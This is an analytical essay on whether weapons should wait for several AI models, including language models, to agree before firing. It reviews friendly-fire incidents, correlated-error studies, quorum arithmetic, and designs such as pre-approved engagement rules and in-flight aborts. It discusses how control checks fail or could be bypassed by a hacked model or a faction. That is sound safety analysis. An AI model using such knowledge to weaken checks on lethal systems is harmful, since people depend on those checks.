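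### A missile that did not exist

The second loss came on 2 April, when a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. By then, units were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. Hawley explains that electromagnetic interference had caused a Patriot radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

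The interceptor carries its own seeker for the last part of its flight. The seeker detected no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot batteries had incorrectly identified both aircraft as threats. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gave the usual account that the F/A-18 was misclassified as a ballistic missile. In a later, more specific account, he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft at all. If they didn't, a different safeguard would have been needed, because a model that checked the identity of aircraft would not have been called on to check one that nobody had proposed shooting at.

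Extra models reading the same radar would probably have accepted the false track, but an independent sensor would have had a better chance of exposing it. A model with access to satellite launch warnings could have rejected the track because no launch had been detected. A second radar elsewhere might also have shown empty sky, unless it had the same interference.

The public accounts don't include how long the tactical director had. In the earlier illustration, a battery relying on its own radar had about 30 seconds, enough to compare the track with a warning feed if the battery was already linked to the feed.

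There may also have been time to abort after the launch. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement while the interceptor was flying, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this was hindsight and that the crews did what they had learned to do. If the board was right, a program monitoring for friendly aircraft near the interceptor's path could have aborted the engagement without having to determine whether the ballistic missile was real.

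Between the two losses, on 25 March, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal. The Patriot did not shoot the F-16 down, perhaps because its crew or software recognised the mistake, or because the pilot fired before they could. The short public account doesn't give the reason or describe what identification each side had. The incident shows that a radar can endanger its own crew by targeting a friendly aircraft, even if no missile is launched at the aircraft.

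### Friendly flights and enemy missiles

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the war. Nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly jets, so Hawley puts the rate of friendly hits at 18 per cent. The system seems very inaccurate by that measure, but much more accurate when the two hits are compared with the number of friendly aircraft in the air.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on Patriot's performance. The task force's public summary compares 41,000 coalition sorties with nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,500 friendly flights per attack. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. A system can identify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still aim nearly a fifth of its shots at friendly aircraft, because it encounters far more of them than enemy missiles.

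The software's error rate was even lower than one in 20,000, because the coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries and a single flight could pass several of them. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances for a mistake, though the true number was certainly lower because many flights never came near a battery. No ordinary test programme runs millions of trials, so testers could easily have missed a fault this rare in a second or third model as well.

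Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training never covered it. The prevailing advice was "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The test results would have helped anyone designing a concurrence rule, because they showed which objects a second model would need to judge differently from the first.

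The Defense Science Board's task force also found that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly and that batteries shared too little information to correct each other's mistakes. It wanted Patriot to move away from fully automated operation and give operators more awareness and control of each engagement. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

The Air Force's later rule that it must approve every Patriot shot was never really tested. Hawley notes that Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign and that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. There were no further friendly losses or successful attacks, but this doesn't prove that the rule prevented such losses or that it would have been harmless if more missiles had come.

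The Army later added more oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

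The combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, displayed the two jets as "unknown". The team there believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the carrier group. This fear was reasonable, as the group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

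The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes several of them in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on people who knew parts of the story, so his details need more caution than the investigation's. The table combines his account with reports of the investigation.

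| Possible source of identification | What went wrong | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Coded friend-or-foe reply | The system failed intermittently, and the crew on watch did not know | TWZ |
| Link 16, the radio network on which aircraft report their position and identity | Weeks of poor performance, then an outage from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm | Air Force Times |
| The ship's main radar | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed | TWZ |
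| A radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had problems | TWZ |
| A receiver that recognises aircraft by their radar emissions | An operator identified the jet and pressed a button to report it, but the computer system held up the message | Station HYPO |
| A separate network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft | It was not working | Station HYPO |
| People on the carrier | At least one said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough | Station HYPO |

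TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* is the fullest published account of these equipment problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the friend-or-foe malfunction and the radar trouble. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only poor training, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge the error strongly enough. The equipment faults are hard to dismiss, because a Navy officer told TWZ that the friend-or-foe problem existed across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis since the shooting.

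Some of these sources reached the crew through the same software, so they were less independent than they look. Eyer writes that faults in the program that assembles the Aegis picture delayed or blocked friend-or-foe replies, aircraft position reports and identifications from radar emissions. If he is right, three models relying on this program would all have received data showing an unknown object approaching during an attack, and they might well have all approved the shot. A model with its own connection to the carrier's list of returning aircraft would have been far more useful than two extra models that relied on the faulty program.

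Eyer also says that an operator had earlier received a valid friend-or-foe reply from the jet. The ship then lost track of it while the radar's coverage was reduced for the helicopter, and when the radar picked it up again, somebody labelled it a missile. A model that stored the earlier track could have flagged that a friendly jet had disappeared near where the new object appeared. This check would have taken a fraction of a second and needed no new sensor.

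No published account gives the number of seconds between this second detection and the launch. If the crew thought they were facing a subsonic sea-skimming missile, the earlier illustration suggests they had up to about 75 seconds for a single shot, but they may have had less if they detected the jets later or wanted time for a second attempt.

The timing after the first launch is clearer. According to Air Force Times, the ship fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 pm Greenwich time. At 11.25 a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer watching the battle for the group had the authority to stop the engagement but did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, longer than any missile in this incident could have stayed in the air.

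Accounts of the second missile conflict. The Washington Times says it "deactivated before impact", which might mean somebody on the ship aborted it. The aircrew said its motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the water. So it is unclear whether the abort window or the pilot's use of his afterburners saved the second jet.

A concurrence rule might have prevented this shot if any one properly connected model could have blocked the launch. The crew could miss the friendly voice on a crowded radio circuit or the electronic message stuck in a queue that Eyer describes, but they would have noticed a firing circuit that stayed open. The same rule would have been dangerous that night, however, because so much of the equipment was faulty. If every source had to confirm that an object was hostile, and a missing response counted as a refusal, the Gettysburg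 could not have fired at the real missiles either.

### Vincennes and Kuwait

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain made the decision to fire, and the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that he had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide after learning of a possible threat.

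The Aegis recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and they associated it with an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

A second model would have been more likely to catch the error here than in either of the Patriot losses or aboard the Gettysburg, because the ship's own data were correct. It could have compared the reported descent with the measured climb almost immediately, and there was time for even a slow model to finish the check. But the captain might not have heeded the result. If he could override the model's refusal, he would have weighed it against officers in the same room who were telling him that the aircraft was attacking.

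We can learn much less from the loss of American fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026. Early accounts blamed air defences on the ground, which led some people to suspect automated systems, but later reports said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot them down. If those reports are correct, a concurrence rule for missile batteries would not have applied. Until investigators publish what the pilot saw and who authorised him to fire, the incident is weak evidence about automation.

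### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. In the first days, unnamed officials told reporters that the attack drone had arrived while an American drone was returning, and that the base might have confused the two. If so, this would be a clear case of defenders holding fire too long because they feared hitting their own aircraft.

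That explanation does not appear to have been established. The Washington Post soon reported an early military assessment that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. It also reported that Tower 22 had electronic equipment to disrupt drones but no weapons to shoot them down. If the base never detected the drone, there was no time to decide, and requiring a second model to agree would not have changed the result.

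If the confusion did happen, requiring models to agree could have made the error more likely. Suppose three models had examined one doubtful track while the base was expecting its own drone. If two had classified it as probably the returning drone and one had disagreed, a rule requiring two approvals to fire would have led the base to hold fire, as it reportedly did. A separate check of the flight list might have revealed that one drone was due and two were approaching, but only if the radar had detected both.

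The base could also have used a lower standard for warning people than for firing. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres a second is first seen 1 kilometre away, 20 seconds before it arrives. If an alarm sounds after 2 seconds, soldiers have 18 seconds to lie down or reach a shelter. A false alarm would only disturb some sleep, so one model flagging a possible threat would be enough to sound it. The Ship Self-Defense System already has a lower standard for alerts than for launches.

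### A one-second wait in a test car

The clearest measurements of a delay added to prevent false alarms come from a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did in the final seconds before the crash.

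| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification returned to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle again, recognised that it could not steer around her, and began a one-second hold on braking |
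| 0.2 | The hold ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |

Uber's engineers had added the hold because the software often reacted to hazards that weren't there. During that second, the system could check the danger and look for another path, or the person in the driver's seat could take over. Uber relied on that person to act in an emergency, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and looked up too late.

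The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour when the hold began and covered almost 19 metres during that second. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, for that second would have cut its speed by roughly 16 miles an hour. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked hard from the start of the hold, it would probably have hit her at between 20 and 30 miles an hour, which is much easier to survive but still dangerous.

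The software also discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict her path. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which was long enough to stop, but did not identify the danger for more than four of those seconds. A weapon that restarted its vote whenever a model changed its label for an object could lose time in the same way.

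The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, built separately from Uber's system, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results probably deserve some scepticism, but no other evidence from these incidents comes as close to a direct test of whether a second system would have helped.

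The benefit depended on Volvo's system being able to brake by itself. If both systems had needed to agree, the car would have waited for Uber's software, and Volvo's system would not have saved anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that Uber later removed the one-second hold and kept Volvo's automatic braking on while the car drove itself.

Letting either system brake on its own is sensible, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, although a car behind may run into the one that stops. The Patriot losses would have been more likely if either of two models could have launched a missile on its own, because one model's mistake would then have been enough to fire on a friendly jet.

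## When waiting for agreement is worth it

Requiring a second model to agree makes false engagements rarer, but it also makes the defence more likely to miss a real threat. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the models err, how often they err together and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a model calls a friendly object hostile 1 per cent of the time and fails to recognise a real threat 2 per cent of the time.

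### Errors under each quorum

Suppose two models each mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy 1 per cent of the time and miss a real missile 2 per cent of the time. If they err independently and both must approve a shot, the chance of firing on a friendly aircraft falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent (0.01 × 0.01), because both models would have to mistake it for an enemy. But the chance of missing a missile rises from 2 per cent to 3.96 per cent (1 − 0.98²), because either model can block the shot.

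Under a quorum of 2 of 3, the system errs only if at least two models are wrong. The calculation used earlier for missed deadlines gives error rates of about 0.03 per cent for false engagements and 0.12 per cent for missed threats. A majority of independent models therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single model.

Real models are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose the second model repeats 60 per cent of the first one's false alarms. Requiring both to approve then cuts false engagements only from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the models share misses to the same degree, missed threats rise to 2.8 per cent instead of 3.96 per cent, because both models often miss the same threats.

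The table gives both calculations for other quorums. For three models with shared mistakes, it assumes the third model also makes three-quarters of the mistakes that the other two share.

| Quorum | False engagements, independent | Missed threats, independent | False engagements, shared mistakes | Missed threats, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.04% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
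| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 3.96% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 5.9% | 0.45% | 3.3% |

The majority quorum loses almost all of its advantage when the models share this many mistakes. It would still stop one hacked or disloyal model from firing alone, but it would do little to prevent accidents.

### How often separately built models err together

There appears to be no public measurement of how often target-recognition models from different developers raise the same false alarm. The nearest evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time.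 This 60 per cent measures something different from the 60 per cent in the illustration. A vote to fire or hold has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always match, and a designer needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and another from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had announced any link between the two models, so a government that bought both would believe it had two independent votes.

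Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how one statement relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and 0.33 on a similar task with only two possible answers. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation φ, the second model repeats a fraction e + φ(1 − e) of the first one's errors. At an error rate of 1 per cent, Kohli's correlations would mean that the second model repeats about a third to two-fifths of the first one's false alarms.

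Pairs varied widely around that average. In Kohli's main test, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.16 and the most similar 0.60, which convert to about 17 and 61 per cent. A designer who measured the overlap before choosing two models could therefore gain much more than one who simply bought from two companies.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports the experiment closest in form to a vote on firing. In it, 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs, some with planted faults. Li and Hai treat each vote as a hidden score that falls on one side of a cutoff, and estimate that the scores of models from different families have a correlation of about 0.6. If each model errs 1 per cent of the time, the second would repeat only about 19 per cent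 of the first one's errors, because two scores with that correlation seldom both land in the extreme tail. Asking the same model several times was nearly useless, because the copies mostly made identical mistakes.

Models that interpret pictures seem to share more errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of them on questions about photographs and found an error correlation of 0.53 between models from different families and 0.67 between models from the same family.

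| Study | Task | Average correlation | Share of one model's false alarms that a second would repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai | Approving or rejecting items | 0.6 (hidden scores) | 19% |
| Kohli | Comparing statements | 0.33–0.39 | 33–40% |
| Bugaud, different families | Questions about photographs | 0.53 | 53% |
| Bugaud, same family | Questions about photographs | 0.67 | 67% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the correlations would stay the same when errors are rare. This is a large assumption, because the models in Kohli's main test were wrong about a third of the time. The results also depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that three leading companies' models made in forecasting events. On this evidence, 60 per cent is a fairly pessimistic assumption for language models and a reasonable one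 for models that interpret pictures.

Each added model helps less than the one before. Kohli estimates that a panel of k models with an average correlation of φ is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models like them would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The best single model did at least as well as the panel in every test, so an armed force might prevent more mistakes by buying one better model than by adding two mediocre ones.

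Li and Hai derive a similar limit for majority votes. If each model is right with probability p and the models' hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of a very large panel approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 99 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the limit is about 0.13 per cent. A majority vote of just three independent models would have an error rate about a quarter as large.

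### Why radar classifiers could share mistakes

These percentages come from questions about text and photographs, so they don't carry over directly to radar, but a likely cause of shared mistakes, training on the same data, does. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested two networks on a standard collection of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle. One network had first been trained on ordinary photographs and the other on about 180,000 radar images. Shaya then trained and tested both on images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a narrow border of ground. Each network learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle, and they still identified the right vehicle 73 and 79 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

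In another test, Shaya trained the networks on simple scenes such as bare soil and tested them among factories, city streets and woodland. The first network's accuracy fell from 97 per cent on familiar scenes to 23 per cent on new ones, and the second network managed only 17 per cent. Shaya did not count how often both were wrong about the same image, but the accuracy figures set a minimum. Even if the two networks' errors had overlapped as little as possible, both would have been wrong on at least 60 per cent of the images. (Two wrong labels do not always lead to a wrong shot, since a classifier that confuses two enemy vehicles still calls the object hostile.)

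Gaps in the training library cause a related problem. When a network's training images showed most vehicle types from the test angle but left out a few, it mostly labelled the missing ones as types it knew. In air defence, the missing type might be an ally's new drone, which several models trained on the same library could all mistake for an enemy drone.

The reliance on background probably matters for cameras and imaging radars that look down at the ground. It matters much less for an air-defence radar that classifies objects by speed, height and path, but models for such a radar can still make the same mistakes if they all learned what a missile's path looks like from the same recordings. The only reliable way to measure the overlap is to run the candidate models on the same friendly tracks and count the false alarms they share. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 friendly tracks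 would give about 100 false alarms per model, which is enough to distinguish an overlap of 20 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

### The decision rule

Waiting for a second model is harmful when the object is hostile and useful when it is friendly. On average, dropping the check does less harm than keeping it when:

h·d·L > (1 − h)·g·F

Here h is the share of tracks that are hostile, d is the number of extra leakers the delay causes per hostile track, and L is the harm from each leaker. g is the number of false engagements the check prevents per friendly track, and F is the harm from each false engagement. The left side is the average harm from waiting, and the right side is the average harm waiting prevents.

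In both cases below, g is 0.004, the drop from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and d is 0.1, which means the delay lets one more hostile missile in ten get through. Such a delay is serious but not extreme, since a ship that always lost its second shot in the earlier sea-skimming example would have a d of 0.16.

In the first case there are about 4,500 friendly tracks for each hostile one, the ratio of coalition sorties to ballistic missile attacks in Iraq in 2003. For each hostile missile, the check prevents 4,500 × 0.004, or 18, false engagements, but it lets one hostile missile in ten through. It therefore prevents 180 false engagements for each missile it lets through, so dropping it would be justified only if such a missile did more than 180 times as much harm as a false engagement. If a false engagement kills a two-person crew and only deaths count, the missile would have to kill more than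 360 people. A conventional warhead would rarely kill that many, but a nuclear one could.

The second case is a raid in which 90 of 100 tracks are hostile. The check now prevents 10 × 0.004, or 0.04, false engagements and lets through 9 missiles. Dropping the check is justified if each missile that gets through does more than about 0.4 per cent as much damage as a false engagement. If shooting down a friendly jet costs $100 million, that threshold is about $440,000 per missile.

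The rule counts only leakers caused by delay, but a second model also blocks some good shots by mistake. If the models share 60 per cent of their misses, these blocked shots add 0.8 percentage points, so d becomes 0.108 and the two results hardly change. Blocked shots matter more when the vote is fast. If the models can vote while the radar is still confirming the track, the vote adds no delay and d falls to 0.008. In the first case, a leaker would then have to do about 2,250 times as much harm as a false engagement before requiring agreement stopped being worthwhile.

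Designers can also use these harms to decide how large a quorum to require, as well as whether to require one. Li and Hai did this with their language models, making the quorum stricter when wrongly approving an item was more harmful. On items held back for testing, this cut the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with always using a majority, and allowing for shared errors raised the reduction to about 16 per cent. Most of the benefit came from matching the quorum to the harms, which needs no new models.

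### Most friendly flights are never candidate targets

Very few of the coalition's sorties could have been mistaken for a missile, and the models would not have needed to vote on most of them. The figure of 180 is calculated as if the models might mistake any friendly sortie for one. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, that assumption would give about 410 false engagements in 41,000 sorties, whereas Patriot shot down two aircraft.

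A better comparison counts only the friendly aircraft that became candidate targets because their speed, height and heading matched a threat's. Nobody has published how many there were. If the models wrongly approve 1 per cent of such candidates, the two losses imply about 200 candidates, or 22 for each of the nine missiles. The calculation can also use the losses directly. A check that prevented 40 per cent of false engagements would have saved 0.8 of an aircraft on average, and a delay that let through one more missile in ten would have added 0.9 of a missile to those that got through. The check then breaks even if a missile getting through is about 0.9 times as bad as a false engagement, down from 180 times in the earlier comparison.

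This changes the answer for the war that the ratio came from. Counting by sorties makes the case for keeping the check look overwhelming, but counting by candidate targets makes it close to even, and a defender who feared chemical warheads would have dropped the check. Two losses are too few to give a reliable rate. A check with independent evidence, such as the published return routes, might have prevented both shootdowns, which would raise the break-even figure to about 2.2.

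The table shows how many times worse a missile getting through must be than a false engagement before dropping the check makes sense. The last column assumes a faster vote that lets through only one more missile in a hundred.

| Situation | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 friendly tracks for each hostile one | 180 | 1,800 |
| Candidate targets only, based on the 2003 losses | 0.9 | 9 |
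| Raid with 90% of tracks hostile | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Making the vote a tenth as harmful would change every figure by a factor of ten, but the first and last situations differ by a factor of about 40,000. No plausible improvement in computing speed could close that gap, so no single setting suits both. If a leaker is ten times as harmful as a false engagement, the check is worth keeping in the first situation and worth dropping in the raid, however carefully engineers design the vote.

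### Who judges which case applies

Armed forces have to estimate what share of tracks will be hostile before they know which ones are, and they have got this badly wrong. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how planners sent Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have justified a high degree of automation. But the coalition soon controlled the air, and the crews spent most of their time watching friendly planes. The planners' assumption no longer held, but the crews were in no position to question the system.

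The US Army later made the choice depend on the type of target. According to Brookings, its air-defence manual says crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. They may use automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. This makes some sense because few friendly objects fly like a ballistic missile. But the Patriot that shot down the British Tornado had labelled it an anti-radiation missile, so even under the later manual the jet would have received less checking. If the models' label decides whether a second vote takes place, a mistaken label can prevent the vote that might have caught the mistake.

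A battery commander has the most recent picture of the attack but also the strongest reason to fear it, since a missile aimed at the radar may kill the crew. A higher headquarters sees more of the airspace but may have only a limited link to the battery, as in the Tornado case. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that armed forces should decide in advance who may suspend an AI system that behaves erratically, because commanders without clear authority will either do nothing or overreact. The same argument applies to suspending a vote between models. Ruzic also points out that a fault in one model would repeat wherever that model runs. A headquarters that suspends the vote for a whole region should therefore expect any false engagements to come in clusters, which makes F higher than for one battery.

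Commanders could reduce the pressure to drop the check by limiting the harm a leaker can do. Larry Lewis, whose argument Brookings reports, recommends letting unmanned systems take more of the risk, so that they can wait or move closer for a better look instead of firing quickly in self-defence. In the formula, a lower L makes waiting worthwhile at a higher hostile share. This option exists only when the threatened object is a replaceable machine, so it doesn't help when a missile is heading for a city.

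The share of objects that are hostile can also differ by direction. During a raid from the sea, nearly every fast object from that side may be hostile, while nearly every object in the return corridor on the landward side is friendly. The Ship Self-Defense System already lets officers set different rules for each sector, so they could suspend the vote to seaward and keep it in the corridor. An enemy who knew this might route missiles through the corridor, where the vote would still delay firing.

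The formula also leaves out deliberate misuse, the main reason to require agreement. In peacetime the hostile share is close to zero, so the formula favours keeping the check, and a plotter inside the country would probably act then. But a plotter who could make the system report a raid would also make it drop the check. A foreign enemy could use cheap decoys to raise the apparent hostile share until the defenders stopped checking and began to fire on their own aircraft. Declaring a raid therefore also needs agreement, ideally between sources that don't share software. The models would vote once for the whole raid instead of once for each shot, so this vote could take several seconds longer than a vote on a single missile.

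## Designs that keep agreement but reduce the delay

In the earlier illustration, a ship facing a supersonic sea-skimming missile loses its second shot if each vote takes more than about 3.4 seconds. Suppose its three large language models need 5 seconds to reach a quorum of 2 of 3. The navy could use faster models. It could also hold the vote earlier or later, set a deadline, require fewer votes in an emergency, or drop the vote for some targets. Each of these saves time, but some of them let one disloyal or hacked model fire the weapon again. (The timings below are illustrative calculations unless they come from a named source.)

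### Agreeing on the rules in advance

The models can vote on a preset engagement rule instead of on each shot. They approve a sector, a set of criteria, a maximum number of missiles and an expiry time, and each model signs the rule digitally. Until the rule expires, the ship fires without another vote at whatever meets the criteria. This saves the full 5 seconds on every shot.

It also gives the models time to test the rule. Testing it on 10,000 recorded friendly flights, at half a second each, takes about 83 minutes on one computer or about 8 minutes on ten. If the rule would have allowed firing on 50 of those flights, the models can reject it and have officers narrow it. A test like this might have shown that the criteria for identifying missiles were broad enough to match the British Tornado in 2003, provided the recordings included jets descending to land.

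Gopalaswamy and Dant give Israel's Home Front Command as a model for Golden Dome. It can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is useful but understates the harm of an error, since a false engagement may kill an aircrew, while a false alarm sends people to a shelter.

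An approved rule can go out of date. On the evening of the Gettysburg shootdown, the carrier launched its strikes around 5 pm. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the Navy reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him, according to the news report *Five minutes of chaos*. A rule the models had approved at 5 pm, using the evening's flight plan, would have been more than six hours old when the ship fired. If rules expired after 30 minutes, the models would have reviewed the plan about a dozen times by then. They would need to start each renewal several minutes early, because otherwise an enemy could make the rule lapse during a raid by jamming the vote.

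If the models vote in advance, a faction can fire only in the areas and at the times that the other models have approved. This protects strongly against a coup if nobody has approved any firing over the capital. The protection is weaker if a missile battery already defends the capital under a standing rule, because whoever controls the program that matches objects to the rule can label a government aircraft as a missile. Using two separately written matching programs would make this harder and add only milliseconds.

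### Stopping the interceptor in flight

Alternatively, one model can launch the interceptor without waiting for the others, which vote during its flight. Suppose the flight lasts 20 seconds. An abort command takes 2 seconds to work, and the interceptor has to stop at least 2 seconds before impact so that its wreckage misses the aircraft. The other models then have 16 seconds to decide.

That is enough for most large language models at low or medium reasoning effort. A radar that turns every 5 seconds can also sweep the object up to three more times, so the models vote on better evidence than they had at launch. This would have helped in the Tornado case, where the Board of Inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

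Sixteen seconds may be too long, however, because the aircraft's crew may eject before the interceptor aborts. The crew of the first jet that the Gettysburg hit ejected just before impact. If the missile had aborted in the last couple of seconds, it would have missed, but the empty jet would still have crashed. The second crew also considered ejecting, and the pilot asked for "one more second", TWZ reports. If the interceptor has to abort 6 seconds before impact to keep the crew from ejecting, the models have 12 seconds.

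The abort window also disappears when the threat is close. An interceptor averaging 800 metres a second and a missile approaching at 850 will meet within 4 seconds if they start less than 6.6 kilometres apart. The abort and the safety margin need those 4 seconds, so the models would have no time to vote.

Open sources clearly show that operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in either automatic or semi-automatic mode. A 1987 U.S. Army Patriot manual describes track-via-missile guidance, in which the missile sends its seeker data to the battery and the battery steers it. Newer Patriot interceptors have their own radar seekers, so to stop one, the battery has to send an abort command instead of just ceasing to steer it.

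The evidence is less direct for the SM-2, the missile that the Gettysburg fired. According to *Standard Missile-2 Block II/III*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, these versions home near the end of their flight on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. If the ship withholds that beam, the missile should miss. A German warship may have shown this unintentionally in February 2024, when it fired at an American drone by mistake. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

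Fox News reported soon after the Gettysburg incident that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the second missile's guidance. The published accounts don't establish whether it did.

Because the SM-2 depends on a radar beam from the ship to hit its target, the models could vote on whether to switch on the beam. This could be safer than an abort command, because the missile would miss unless enough models approved. Witte, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that missiles that home on reflected energy occupy one of a ship's few illuminating radars if they need it throughout their flight. The SM-2 needs the beam only near the end, so the models could vote earlier without occupying a radar that another missile could use. This would not work for missiles with their own radar, such as the newer SM-6.

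It is harder to tell whether crews can abort interceptors that work in space. The SM-3 receives guidance from its ship for much of the flight, but a small homing vehicle separates about 30 seconds before impact and steers itself from then on. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-27.3*, a manual on American defences against long-range missiles, lists a communications system for reaching interceptors in flight. Links that can carry new target data could presumably carry an abort command too, but their existence doesn't prove that crews can send one.

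| Weapon | Whether the models could stop it after firing |
|---|---|
| Patriot | Yes, operators can already abort |
| SM-2 | Probably, by withholding the ship's radar beam |
| SM-3 | Unclear, and least likely in the last 30 seconds |
| US interceptors against long-range missiles | Unclear, though a communications link exists |
| Guns | No |
| Lasers and jammers | No recall, though the crew can switch them off |

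Switching off a laser may save a friendly drone if the beam has not yet burned through, but the beam could blind a camera or a pilot almost immediately. Switching off a jammer ends the interference but does not restore the messages it has already blocked.

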